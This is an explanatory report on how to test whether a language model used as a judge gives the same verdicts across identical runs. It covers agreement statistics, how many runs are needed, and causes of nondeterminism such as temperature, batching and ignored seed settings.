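# Choosing a Language Model as a Judge by Testing Its Self-Consistency

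## What is a judge model, and what does it mean for one to be self-consistent?

A judge model is a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) that a developer prompts to grade or compare the outputs of other models. This practice is called "LLM-as-a-judge". Developers use judges to rank models on public leaderboards, to check that a new version of a product still works, and to supply the rewards used to train other models. One common way to choose a judge is to run each candidate several times on identical material and count how often its verdicts change. This test is cheap because it needs no human labels.

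### Why developers use models as judges

A short program can grade a numerical answer by comparing it with an answer key, but a summary or a piece of advice has no single right form. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE score a text by how many words it shares with reference texts. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) points out that this approach works well for translation when several references exist, but fails on more open-ended tasks such as summarization or general chat.

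Human readers can grade such texts, but this can be expensive. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) paid people roughly £10 an hour to label two sets of 600 sentences each for sentiment and toxicity. They collected ten ratings per sentence for one set and fifteen for the other, about 15,000 in all. By contrast, Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, spent about $33 on two pilot studies that requested some 3,700 verdicts from judge models.

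Early results also encouraged the switch. In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues published MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions for chatbots, and reported that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time. Judges now run in hundreds of documented commercial deployments, according to *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026). Anthropic, the developer of Claude, gives the example of Descript, a video-editing company that moved from manual grading to model graders. Descript's product team defined the criteria, and humans periodically calibrate the graders. But Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite an analysis of text-generation research in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used a judge explicitly validated it against human judgment.

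### Three forms of verdict

A verdict is a judge's output for one item, and it usually takes one of three forms. The simplest is pass or fail on a single criterion. In SummaC, a benchmark that Haldar and Hockenmaier use, the judge reads a news article and a summary and decides whether they agree. One summary fails because it reports a whale's capture off the Western Isles, while its article describes a white humpback whale swimming up Australia's east coast. A rubric is a list of such criteria for one answer.

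A judge can also choose between two answers. On MT-Bench, it reads two chatbots' replies to the same questions and picks the first, the second or a tie. A judge can instead give numerical scores. On the SummEval benchmark, for example, a garbled summary of a football transfer story gets 3 out of 5 for coherence and 4 for fluency.

The form affects how steady the verdicts are, because a judge asked to pick a winner between two nearly equal answers is apt to change its choice. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, gave two small OpenAI models 29 questions, each with a pair of good answers, and repeated every judgment 50 times. When the judges scored each answer separately on a ten-point scale, the average gap within a pair was only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. When they had to compare the answers directly, they still picked winners, but on average 13.6% of their choices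 went against the majority of their own verdicts on the same pair.

### One answer, three runs

Suppose a company's rubric for its customer-service assistant contains the criterion "the reply states the refund deadline". The judge passes one reply. The developer submits the same reply twice more with the same prompt and settings, and the judge passes it the first time and fails it the second.

A run is one complete pass over the material, with nothing changed between passes. Self-consistency is the degree to which a judge's verdicts agree across runs. The judge is only partly self-consistent on this item, since one verdict in three differs from the majority. Various formulas turn such counts into a figure for a whole set of items. The disagreement comes from how the model produces its verdict, because neither the reply nor the instructions changed.

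The three verdicts disagree, so at least one is wrong if the reply either states the deadline or does not. Repeating the judgment reveals this error without any human label, but not which verdict to trust. Three passes in a row would not have shown whether the verdict was correct. Some criteria also have no clear answer for a given text. Yorke (2026) notes in *Behind Aggregate Scores* that repeated runs cannot distinguish an ambiguous item from an unstable judge, because both produce the same pattern.

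### What a changed verdict does

The harm a stray "fail" does depends on how the developer uses it. A leaderboard averages hundreds of verdicts, so many changes cancel out. Yorke had GPT-4.1 compare two models' stored answers to the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. Across three identical runs, the overall score stayed between 52.8 and 54.0 out of 100, but any two runs disagreed on an average of 21.2% of prompts about which model won or whether they tied. Between the first two runs, 105 outcomes changed, 56 toward one model and 49 toward the other. Yorke deliberately picked two closely matched models, so the disagreement rate is probably higher than in most comparisons.

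Even a one-point change can alter a model's rank when other models have similar scores. The model that Yorke tested ranked 11th, 7th and 11th in the three runs when placed among 27 others. Ayyagari's results also show that a ranking's stability depends on the gaps between models. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge of ten models on Arena-Hard, pairs of runs disagreed on about 5% of verdicts, but the top three and top five contained the same models in all ten runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdicts at almost the same rate, but the membership of its top three differed in at least half of all pairs of runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed only 0.13% of verdicts, but its top five differed in more than a third of the pairs because two models were nearly tied for fifth place. A ranking can therefore be unstable even when few verdicts change, or stable when a moderate share do.

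Changes in a judge's verdicts have less room to cancel out in a release gate, an automatic check that decides whether a new version of a product ships. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes typical rules. Its gate promotes a version that meets every threshold, holds one that narrowly misses, and rolls back one that falls far short. These rules are deterministic, but a judge's scores may not be. With 20 test cases and a 95% threshold, a version with 19 passes ships, but it would not ship if one of those passes became a fail.

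For this reason, *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for testing business software agents, requires three to five trials of each case and passes the case only if every trial succeeds. Its trials repeat both the agent's work and the check, so they catch instability in either. If the judge passes the refund reply two times in three, a single-run gate lets the reply through 67% of the time, while a gate that requires three passes lets it through about 30% of the time (two-thirds cubed, or 8/27).

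In training, the verdict becomes part of a reward. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual calculation, which divides the total weight of the criteria an answer meets by the total of the positive weights. An answer that meets three of four equally weighted criteria scores 0.75, but if the judge reverses one of those three verdicts, the score falls to 0.50. The training method used in the paper rewards each answer relative to other answers to the same question, so this change can make a good answer rank below a worse one.

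*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that an unstable judge adds this kind of noise whatever its accuracy. The paper's own judge appeared stable in a small check, where ten gradings of each of ten fixed solutions agreed on the rubric criteria at a rate of 0.983. Training can also tolerate a good deal of random error. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, concludes that random grading errors mostly slow learning, though they sometimes lower final accuracy too. In one experiment it reviews, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, and a Qwen model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. A Llama model in the same experiment collapsed when the rewards on 30% of questions were flipped.

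### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Self-consistency is one of four properties that people have in mind when they call a judge reliable. The refund reply can separate them.

| Property | What the developer compares | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | Verdicts from the same judge on identical input | Pass, pass, fail |
| Stability when irrelevant details change | Verdicts before and after a rewording or a swap in the order of answers | Pass when the criterion says "deadline", fail when it says "time limit" |
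| Agreement with other judges | Verdicts from different judges on the same input | One model passes the reply, another fails it |
| Accuracy | The verdict and a human or otherwise verified label | Pass on every run, though the reply gives no deadline |

A self-consistent judge can still be wrong, just as a bathroom scale can read three kilos too high every morning. *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* (Schroeder and Wood-Doughty, 2024) was early to separate reliability from accuracy and from how well a model's stated confidence matches its results. Norman and colleagues call repeatability necessary but insufficient. In their extreme case, a judge that always prefers whichever answer comes first would agree with itself perfectly across runs, but its preference would have nothing to do with quality.

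Self-consistency is the baseline for testing the other properties. If a judge changes some verdicts when given the same input again, a developer who rewords the prompt and sees new verdicts can't tell whether the rewording caused them. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of 880 items, therefore compares each judge's agreement across reworded prompts with its agreement when the prompt is repeated unchanged. Across 25 judges, rewording lowered agreement below that baseline on all four tasks.

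The same baseline helps when comparing different judges. Yorke measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.763 between repeated runs of GPT-4.1 with nothing changed, and between 0.435 and 0.549 for pairs of different models among GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gap suggests that the models differ by more than run-to-run noise, though Yorke ran Claude and Gemini only once each and with somewhat different settings.

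Agreement between judges is not accuracy either, because two judges can share a mistake. In practice, the two are not always kept separate. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, take their "gold" labels from a majority vote of three stronger models, so a match with those labels is, strictly, agreement with other judges.

### Other uses of the word

"Self-consistency" is also the name of a prompting method for getting better answers, in which a developer samples several answers to a question from one model and keeps the most common one. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), an audit of judge reliability, cites a paper on it, *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. In this report, self-consistency means a property of judges that a developer measures. The prompting method can also be applied to a judge, by running it several times and keeping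 the majority verdict. Haldar and Hockenmaier did this with three runs on SummaC, and the majority matched human labels slightly better than single runs did.

Even papers on judge models use "self-consistency" to mean different things. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) uses it for stability under translation and paraphrase, which belongs in the second row of the table. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) uses it to mean that a model's written explanation supports its verdict. Conversely, Haldar and Hockenmaier call agreement across identical runs "self-reliability", and Yagubyan calls it "intra-judge consistency". Anyone comparing published figures has to check what the researchers repeated and what they changed.

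### The choice is a configuration

A judge is a configuration made up of a model, its prompt, its temperature and its reasoning setting. Developers tend to refer to it by the model's name alone, such as "Claude" or "Gemini". Temperature controls how much randomness enters the model's choice of each token, or fragment of text. The reasoning setting controls how much the model reasons before it answers. Temperature alone can make a large difference. Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

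The term comes from *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026), where it means the model and prompt together. Zhang wrote twelve versions of a prompt asking whether a response was harmful, all with the same definition of harm, and gave them to Claude Sonnet 4.6 at temperature 0. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses that the judge marked harmful ranged from 13.3% under one version to 37.5% under another. Zhang did not rerun any version unchanged, so some of that spread could be noise. But noise of the size Yorke measured, about one point in an overall score, would explain little of it.

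The prompt also affects a judge's self-consistency. Under eight sets of instructions, the share of outcomes that changed when Yorke reran GPT-4.1 ranged from 2.0% to 21.2%. Outcomes changed least when the instructions asked for only a verdict, with no reasoning. Such instructions may also make the judge less useful. Under one set of them, ties rose from 18.5% of outcomes to 43.5%, and frequent ties give less information about which answer is better.

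Not every setting matters this much. Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested ten reasoning models as judges of whether answers were correct, and lowering the reasoning effort from medium to low affected neither their accuracy nor their leniency. The choice of model caused more variation than any other choice. More detailed prompts left accuracy almost unchanged but made the judges stricter. Wrong answers marked as correct fell from 81.3% to 52.4% of their errors. The study did not compare these changes with reruns under the same settings, so it does not show whether the verdicts would repeat.

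The model's name is a sensible place to start, but a self-consistency figure applies to the whole configuration tested, including the prompt. A developer who rewrites the prompt after the test needs to repeat the test.

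## How is self-consistency measured, and how many runs does it take?

A self-consistency test produces a table of verdicts with one row per item and one column per run. Researchers summarize such tables in different ways, and the same table can give 90% under one measure and 97% under another.

### Counting agreement across runs

Suppose a judge gives pass-or-fail verdicts on 100 items in each of three runs. It passes 80 items every time and fails 10 every time. Of the remaining 10, it passes five in two runs and five in only one.

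All-run agreement is the share of items on which every run gives the same verdict. It is 90% here because all three runs agree on 90 of the 100 items and split two to one on the other 10. Pairwise self-agreement is the chance that two randomly chosen runs agree on an item. Only one of the three pairs of runs agrees on a split item, so the average over all items is 93.3%. The majority-match rate is the share of verdicts that match the judge's majority verdict on the same item. Of the 300 verdicts, 10 differ from the majority, so the rate is 96.7%. The flip rate is the share of runs on a single item that differ from the majority. It is zero for the 90 unanimous items and one-third for the 10 split items, so it averages 3.3%.

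In the formulas below, N is the number of items and R the number of runs. On item i, nᵢₖ runs return verdict k, and mᵢ runs return the most common verdict.

| Measure | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| All-run agreement | (number of items with mᵢ = R) / N | 90% |
| Pairwise self-agreement | Σᵢ Σₖ nᵢₖ(nᵢₖ − 1) / (N × R × (R − 1)) | 93.3% |
| Majority-match rate | Σᵢ mᵢ / (N × R) | 96.7% |
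| Flip rate of item i | 1 − mᵢ / R | 0% or 33.3% (mean 3.3%) |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ (explained below) | 0.74 |

With three pass-or-fail runs, any one of the three agreement percentages can be calculated from another, because each depends only on how many items split. With more runs, this is no longer always possible. If a judge passes an item 90% of the time, three runs will all agree 73% of the time, but ten runs will all agree only 35% of the time, although the judge is equally stable in both cases. Pairwise self-agreement on this item averages 82% however many runs there are. The majority-match rate overstates consistency when there are few runs, because each verdict counts toward the majority it is compared with. A judge that decided by tossing a coin would match its own majority 75% of the time on average over three runs, and about 56% over fifty.

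Published results show gaps of this kind. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 incomplete reviews by AI agents eight times each, deciding whether the agent had admitted that the review was incomplete, failed to mention it, or claimed full coverage. All eight verdicts agreed on 91.1% of the reviews, while a single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time. In Ayyagari's test of Gemini 2.5 Pro on Arena-Hard, any two runs disagreed on about 5% of comparisons, but the verdict changed at least once in the ten runs on 12.5% of them.

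### Correcting for chance

High raw agreement is easier to reach when one verdict is much more common than the other. Of the 300 verdicts in the example, 255 are passes. If all 300 were randomly reassigned to the items, two verdicts on the same item would still agree 74.4% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha measures how far the judge's agreement exceeds this chance rate.

Alpha is 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ. Dₒ is the observed disagreement between pairs of runs, or one minus pairwise self-agreement, and Dₑ is the disagreement among shuffled verdicts. If the table holds n verdicts, and nₖ of them are of kind k, then Dₑ = 1 − Σₖ nₖ(nₖ − 1) / (n(n − 1)). In the example, Dₒ is 6.7% and Dₑ is 25.6%, so alpha is about 0.74. An alpha of 1 means that the runs always agree, and an alpha near 0 means that they agree no more often than shuffled verdicts would. Researchers usually call a chance-corrected figure like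 this test–retest reliability. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, cites the convention that an alpha above 0.67 is acceptable and one above 0.80 is good.

A second judge passes 90 items every time and passes each of the other 10 in two of three runs. Its all-run agreement, pairwise self-agreement and majority-match rate are the same as the first judge's, but its alpha is about −0.03. It never failed the same item twice, so its fails look random. A judge that passed every item every time would have perfect raw agreement but an undefined alpha, because the formula would divide zero by zero.

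A low alpha may come from the items rather than the judge, though. If all 100 replies deserve to pass, even an excellent judge that wrongly fails a few will get an alpha near zero. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) describes a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 short science answers against ten-line checklists. KR-20, a reliability coefficient, was 0.522 for Haiku's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct verdicts, so a perfect judge would have looked equally unreliable. In simulations, Zhu held the judge's error rate at 4.72% and varied only how much the answers differed in quality, and the average coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68.

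KR-20 measures consistency across the lines of a checklist, not across runs. But alpha also depends on the choice of items, because it compares disagreement with the spread of the verdicts. A developer therefore needs to see alpha next to the raw agreement and the judge's pass rate, and needs a test set that includes items that should fail.

### Scores instead of verdicts

When a judge gives scores from 1 to 10, counting exact matches treats a change from 8 to 9 the same as a change from 2 to 9. The intraclass correlation (ICC) accounts for the size of each change. It is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between items rather than differences between runs on the same item. An ICC of 1 means that each item gets the same score in every run.

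The ICC has the same weakness as alpha. Yagubyan found ICCs of 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini over 50 scorings of each answer, and by the usual rule a value below 0.60 is poor to moderate. But the answers were all good, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so they differed little in quality. Repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. If the judges were just as noisy on a set of answers whose quality varied with a standard deviation of 2 points, the ICC would be about 0.92. For a developer who wants to know whether an 8 differs from a 9, the standard deviation of 0.6 points is more useful than either ICC.

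In an early study of judge reliability, Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024) used another coefficient, McDonald's omega. The calculation treats all runs as imperfect readings of one underlying judgment and estimates how strongly each run reflects it. Omega is the share of variation in the combined runs that comes from that judgment. They had three small open models, versions of Starling, Llama 3 and Gemma, choose the best of five answers to each of 55 questions from three benchmarks. Each model repeated every choice 100 times at each of five temperatures.

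At temperatures above zero, omega ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. At temperature zero, it was exactly 1 for every judge on every benchmark. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty did not take this as proof of reliability, because a judge whose randomness is fixed may repeat the same unlucky draw. They also compared one run from each of the three judges, and agreement between the judges ranged from 0.17 to 1.00 across the 100 repetitions. Their point that one run is a sample has held up well.

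Omega is harder to interpret. Llama's omega on one benchmark rose from 0.66 to 0.71 as the temperature went from 0.25 to 1, though more randomness should make verdicts less stable. Omega was designed for numerical scores, but these judges chose among lettered answers with no natural order. It also describes all 100 runs together, so it rises as runs are added and is not comparable with alpha.

### Different measures under one name

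Published percentages are hard to compare even when the researchers all repeated identical input. Norman and colleagues use "self-consistency" for the majority-match rate, while other papers use it for all-run agreement. The judge in the 100-item example would score 96.7% on the first measure and 90% on the second.

"Flip rate" is just as ambiguous. Yagubyan uses it, as this report does, for the share of runs that disagree with the majority. Ayyagari uses it for the share of run pairs that disagree with each other, which is one minus pairwise self-agreement. The example judge has a flip rate of 3.3% by Yagubyan's definition and 6.7% by Ayyagari's.

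The difference can mislead researchers about their own results. Yagubyan reports a mean flip rate of about 14% and concludes that roughly one evaluation in seven would change on a second run. But a second run can differ from the first when either one departs from the majority. Yagubyan's flip rates for each question imply that two trials by GPT-4o-mini would disagree at least 18% of the time, although its mean flip rate is only 13.3%.

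Researchers also have to decide what counts as a change. Ayyagari counts a move from a win to a tie as a full flip. Yorke showed GPT-4.1 each pair of answers in both orders and averaged the two verdicts, so a slight preference in one order and a tie in the other counted as a win. When Yorke counted such cases as ties instead, the runs disagreed on 19.3% of prompts, down from 21.2%.

### Fifty trials of the same question

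Yagubyan repeated each judgment far more times than most studies do. The study used 29 tasks in ten categories, including writing, coding, mathematics and ethics. For each task, Yagubyan paired an answer from GPT-4o-mini with one from GPT-4o, choosing answers of similar quality. The two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared every pair 50 times at temperature 1 and could declare a tie.

The mean flip rate was 13.6% overall, 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, but most items were much steadier than that. The median was 4% for GPT-4o-mini and 6% for GPT-4.1-mini, and each judge gave the same verdict in all 50 trials on at least eight of the 29 tasks. Most of the changes came from a minority of items. Eight tasks per judge had flip rates above 20%, and GPT-4o-mini had four at 44% or 46%, close to a coin toss. The highest flip rate, 56%, came from a reasoning task on which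 GPT-4.1-mini's most common verdict was a tie. Yagubyan describes this as worse than an even split, but a flip rate can reach about two-thirds when there are three possible verdicts.

Some of this instability has causes other than chance. Yagubyan randomized the order of the two answers from trial to trial, so a judge that favored whichever answer came first would have changed its verdict for that reason alone. Temperature also mattered, as the mean flip rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9% in ten further trials per task at temperature zero.

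Yagubyan also tried a second prompt on ten of the tasks, with 20 trials per judge under each prompt. The majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 judge-task pairs, and flip rates changed by an average of 13.4 percentage points. The second prompt told the judge to think step by step, so it differed in more than wording. The study also lacks the baseline that *JudgeSense* uses, which repeats the same prompt unchanged. When a judge's verdicts on an item split almost evenly, two separate sets of 20 trials can produce different majorities even under the same prompt.

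To find out how many trials are needed for a stable verdict, Yagubyan repeatedly drew small random samples from the 50 trials and checked whether the majority in each sample matched the majority of all 50. A single trial matched 86.6% of the time, three trials about 90%, and 11 trials 95%. These are averages over easy and hard items. For the 14 steadier tasks, three trials were enough to reach 95%. For the other 15 tasks, reaching even 90% took 15 trials.

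What Yagubyan calls "incorrect outcomes" are departures from the judge's own majority verdict, which may itself be wrong. The study has no human labels to check it against. The figure of 11 trials also depends on the choice of close pairs. Yagubyan acknowledges that a developer whose items mostly have a clear winner would need fewer.

### How many runs are enough

Norman and colleagues recommend at least three runs at temperature zero, Ayyagari at least five, and Yagubyan ten or more. The right number depends on whether the developer wants to measure how stable the judge is on average or identify which verdicts to trust.

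To estimate a judge's average inconsistency, a few runs on each of many items work better than many runs on each of a few. Yagubyan collected 1,450 comparisons per judge, 50 on each of 29 tasks, and the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o-mini's mean flip rate ran from 7.7% to 19.4%. Yorke collected about the same number of outcomes, three on each of 500 prompts, and the interval around the 21.2% disagreement rate ran from 18.4% to 24.1%. Yorke's interval is half as wide, though each outcome took two calls to the judge. Extra runs make the estimate more precise for the items already in the test, but they add no information about how the judge handles other items.

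*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) works out a similar trade-off for benchmark scores. In Anand's model, part of the error comes from random differences between runs, and part comes from some systems doing better on some items. Doubling the number of items halves both parts, while doubling the number of runs halves only the first. Anand used three runs because a single run cannot separate random noise from real differences in how a judge treats particular answers.

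Testing whether an individual verdict is stable takes many more runs. If the judge has a 10% chance of departing from its usual verdict on an item, it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a departure. Three identical verdicts are therefore weak evidence of stability, although a majority vote over three runs would still give the usual verdict on this item 97% of the time. If the judge gives its usual verdict only 60% of the time, a majority vote over 11 runs matches that verdict about 75% of the time, and reaching 95% takes about 65 runs. On such an item, the developer would do better to clarify the criterion or ask a person than to add more runs.

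More runs are useless if the system doesn't repeat the judgment. Anand sent requests through a gateway that stored earlier responses, and at first 99.8% of the repeats were exact copies, which made the judges look perfectly self-consistent. The problem was visible in the response identifiers in the logs. A developer can avoid it by turning caching off and checking that each run has produced new responses.

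Anand audited 628 papers on evaluation with language models and found, using automated coding, that only 20% reported whether the researchers had run the evaluation more than once.

### Comparing two judges

Two candidate judges should be run on the same items the same number of times, because a judge tested on easier items will look more stable. Even then, a small difference may depend on which items happen to be in the test. In the 100-item example, the judge's three runs agree on 90 items. Suppose a second judge's three runs agree on 95 of the same 100. Four items are unstable for both judges, six only for the first, and one only for the second, so the five-point lead comes from just seven items.

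A paired bootstrap estimates how much such a lead could vary. The developer draws 100 items at random from the test set, putting each one back, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each drawn item keeps all of its verdicts from both judges. The developer then recalculates the difference in all-run agreement and repeats the procedure thousands of times. The middle 95% of these differences forms the confidence interval.

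Here the interval runs from about 0 to 10 percentage points, so we can't tell which judge is steadier. With 400 items and the same proportions, the interval would be about 2.5 to 7.5 points, and the rival's lead would be clear. Yorke used this method with 20,000 draws to compare setups of the same judge, keeping all of a prompt's runs together.

When several items come from one document, the developer has to resample whole documents. If a judge checks one report against ten criteria, a confusing passage may make several verdicts inconsistent at once, so the ten verdicts provide less information than ten independent ones. In Zhu's data, the 180 answers came from only 13 questions, and answers to the same question shared a checklist. Zhu resampled whole questions and got an interval of 2.6% to 6.9% around the judge's 4.72% error rate. Treating all 1,800 verdicts as independent would have given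 an interval of about 3.7% to 5.7%, less than half as wide.

Small spot checks are especially uncertain. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a judge named Luna gave the same verdict twice on 71 of 82 pairs, or 86.6%. If the pairs were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 78% to 92%, but they came from two graded units in each panel of the study, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

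### Small variation and close ranks

Dalerci and colleagues compared the variation in their judge's scores with the gaps between ranks on MÖVE, which covers 39 models and tasks such as summarizing official documents and answering questions about them. Their judge, GPT-4o-mini at temperature zero with a fixed random seed, scored 200 instances per task ten times each on measures such as factual correctness.

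The scores for a single instance, on a scale from 0 to 1, had a standard deviation of about 0.05 across the ten runs. Averaging over 200 instances removed most of this variation, and the 95% intervals for the mean scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide. That is precise enough to tell a strong model from a weak one, but the 39 models' overall scores for question answering all lie between 0.49 and 0.70, so adjacent models in the ranking are on average less than 0.006 apart. Dalerci and colleagues therefore advise readers to treat the rankings as broad tiers.

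Rerunning the judge may not settle the order of such neighbors, because the choice of prompts also adds uncertainty. Ayyagari separated the two sources of uncertainty in Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking of ten models on Arena-Hard, which has nine pairs of neighbors. Run-to-run variation alone left the order of three pairs in doubt, and including the uncertainty from the choice of prompts raised that to six. Ayyagari then averaged out the judge's variation to imitate a perfectly repeatable judge, and six pairs were still in doubt.

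## Why does the same judge change its verdict on the same input?

A judge writes its verdict one token at a time. The model scores every possible next token, and software uses the scores to pick a token. The verdict can change on the same input because the pick may be random, the scores may vary slightly between runs, or the company that hosts the model may change it between tests.

### Sampling and temperature

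The software turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula. If token k has score zₖ and the temperature is T, its probability is exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T). The software then draws a token at random using these probabilities. Lowering T widens the gaps between the scaled scores, so the leading token gets a larger share of the probability. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score instead, which is called greedy decoding.

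Suppose a judge answers in one word whether a customer-service reply states the refund deadline. At temperature 1, "pass" has a probability of 55% and "fail" has 45%, so two runs will disagree 49.5% of the time (2 × 0.55 × 0.45). At temperature 0, the judge passes the reply every time, so repeated runs don't reveal that "fail" was nearly as probable as "pass" at temperature 1.

Intermediate temperatures reduce disagreement between runs much more on some items than on others. The table gives the chance that two runs disagree when the judge's preference is weak, moderate or strong.

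| Probabilities at temperature 1 | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.1 | T = 0 (in theory) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% / 45% | 49.5% | 48.0% | 20.9% | 0% |
| 75% / 25% | 37.5% | 18.0% | under 0.01% | 0% |
| 95% / 5% | 9.5% | 0.6% | under 0.01% | 0% |

Numerical scores also spread out as the temperature rises. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation of the five scores was 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. The judge's mean scores still had a correlation of about 0.88 with the responses' known level of sycophancy at all three temperatures. But the responses came from only three widely spaced levels, which made their ranking easy to preserve.

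Some models are much more sensitive to temperature than others. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, asked models each multiple-choice question ten times. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model gave the same answer at least nine times on 79% of questions at temperature 0.3, but only 50% at temperature 1. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the share fell only from 98% to 94%. A possible reason, based on the softmax formula, is that temperature matters little when one token scores far higher than the rest. This would apply to judges too, although the models in the study were answering questions rather than judging.

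### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same verdict

Greedy decoding would always produce the same text if the scores were always the same, but the scores can differ because computers round. A computer that kept only three significant digits would calculate (1,230 + 4) + 4 as 1,230, since it would round 1,234 down each time, but it would calculate 1,230 + (4 + 4) as 1,240. A language model adds up a huge number of terms, so the order of the additions can slightly change a score.

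The order of the additions changes with the size of the batch. A server processes requests from several users together, and the programs that do the arithmetic split up long sums differently for different batch sizes. A judge's scores therefore depend slightly on how busy the server is, even though no information passes between users. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, shows that a graphics chip can multiply the same matrices 1,000 times and get exactly the same result each time, so rounding alone doesn't explain the variation.

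Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, but then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City".

Many large models also use a mixture-of-experts design, in which a small network routes each token to a few of many subnetworks. Routing can magnify small differences, because a rounding difference can change which subnetwork is chosen when two are nearly tied. But routing does not necessarily add randomness of its own. The Qwen model in the Feynman test is a mixture of experts, and all 1,000 answers became identical when Thinking Machines Lab used programs that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size.

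Hosted models show the same kind of variation. *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* (2025) tested five of them on eight tasks, ten times each, with settings meant to make the output deterministic. Accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs, and no model repeated its outputs consistently on every task.

The evidence from judges is harder to interpret. Yagubyan found that GPT-4.1-mini still changed its verdict on 7 of 29 tasks at temperature 0, and its verdicts on one of them split evenly. Yagubyan attributes this to rounding and batching. But if the order of the two answers was random in these trials, as it was in the main experiment, a preference for the first answer could also explain the changes.

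Developers who run their own models can now remove this source of variation. The *batch invariance* page for vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models, describes a setting that does this on recent hardware such as Nvidia's H100 chips. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode for SGLang, a rival program. Removing the variation slows processing. In the Thinking Machines Lab test, a batch of 1,000 requests to a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26. Microsoft Research's *LLM-42* traces the problem to the same cause but proposes a different fix, which verifies the output as the model generates it.

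Hosted services generally do not offer this option. tianpan.co's *temperature zero is not determinism* (2026), a post on an engineering blog, recommends that teams using these services keep good records instead of expecting exact repeats. Anthropic tells developers that results "will not be fully deterministic" even at temperature 0, according to RubyDoc.info's reference page for the temperature setting.

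### Test software that leaves the temperature unset

A developer may believe that a judge runs at temperature 0 when it doesn't. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, found this problem in evaluation software that Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) released as open source in September 2025. The software calls a judge without specifying a temperature or a seed (a number meant to make random draws repeatable), so the company hosting the judge silently applies its default temperature of 1.0.

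Tamba ran the judge repeatedly on identical input, and its verdicts on items near the boundary between pass and fail changed from run to run. On the worst items, disagreement reached about 50% over 20 runs.

Tamba then tested how much a fixed temperature would help, with 690 calls to models from two providers under five sampling configurations. Temperature 0 reduced the verdict changes but did not eliminate them. Verdicts on one or two of seven borderline items still changed even when Tamba set top_k to 1, which restricts the software to the most probable token. If the providers applied that option correctly, random sampling can't explain the remaining changes, so the model's token scores must have varied between calls.

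Those seven items were borderline cases, so one or two in seven does not estimate how often verdicts change across a whole safety evaluation. The finding about the missing setting is more broadly useful, because any developer can check for it by reading the code. Tamba also recommends that evaluation software report, alongside a judge's scores, how often the judge gives different verdicts on the same input.

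Even an explicit setting may not take effect. Agno, a toolkit for building AI agents, used to drop a temperature of 0 when it called Claude, because its code checked whether the temperature was "true" and Python treats zero as false. As Agno's *honor temperature 0 on claude for deterministic output* explains, the request then fell back to a default near 1.0. According to tianpan.co's *the deterministic seed your eval suite set that your provider quietly ignored* (2026), some services have also accepted a seed without using it, so a test log can record a seed that had no effect.

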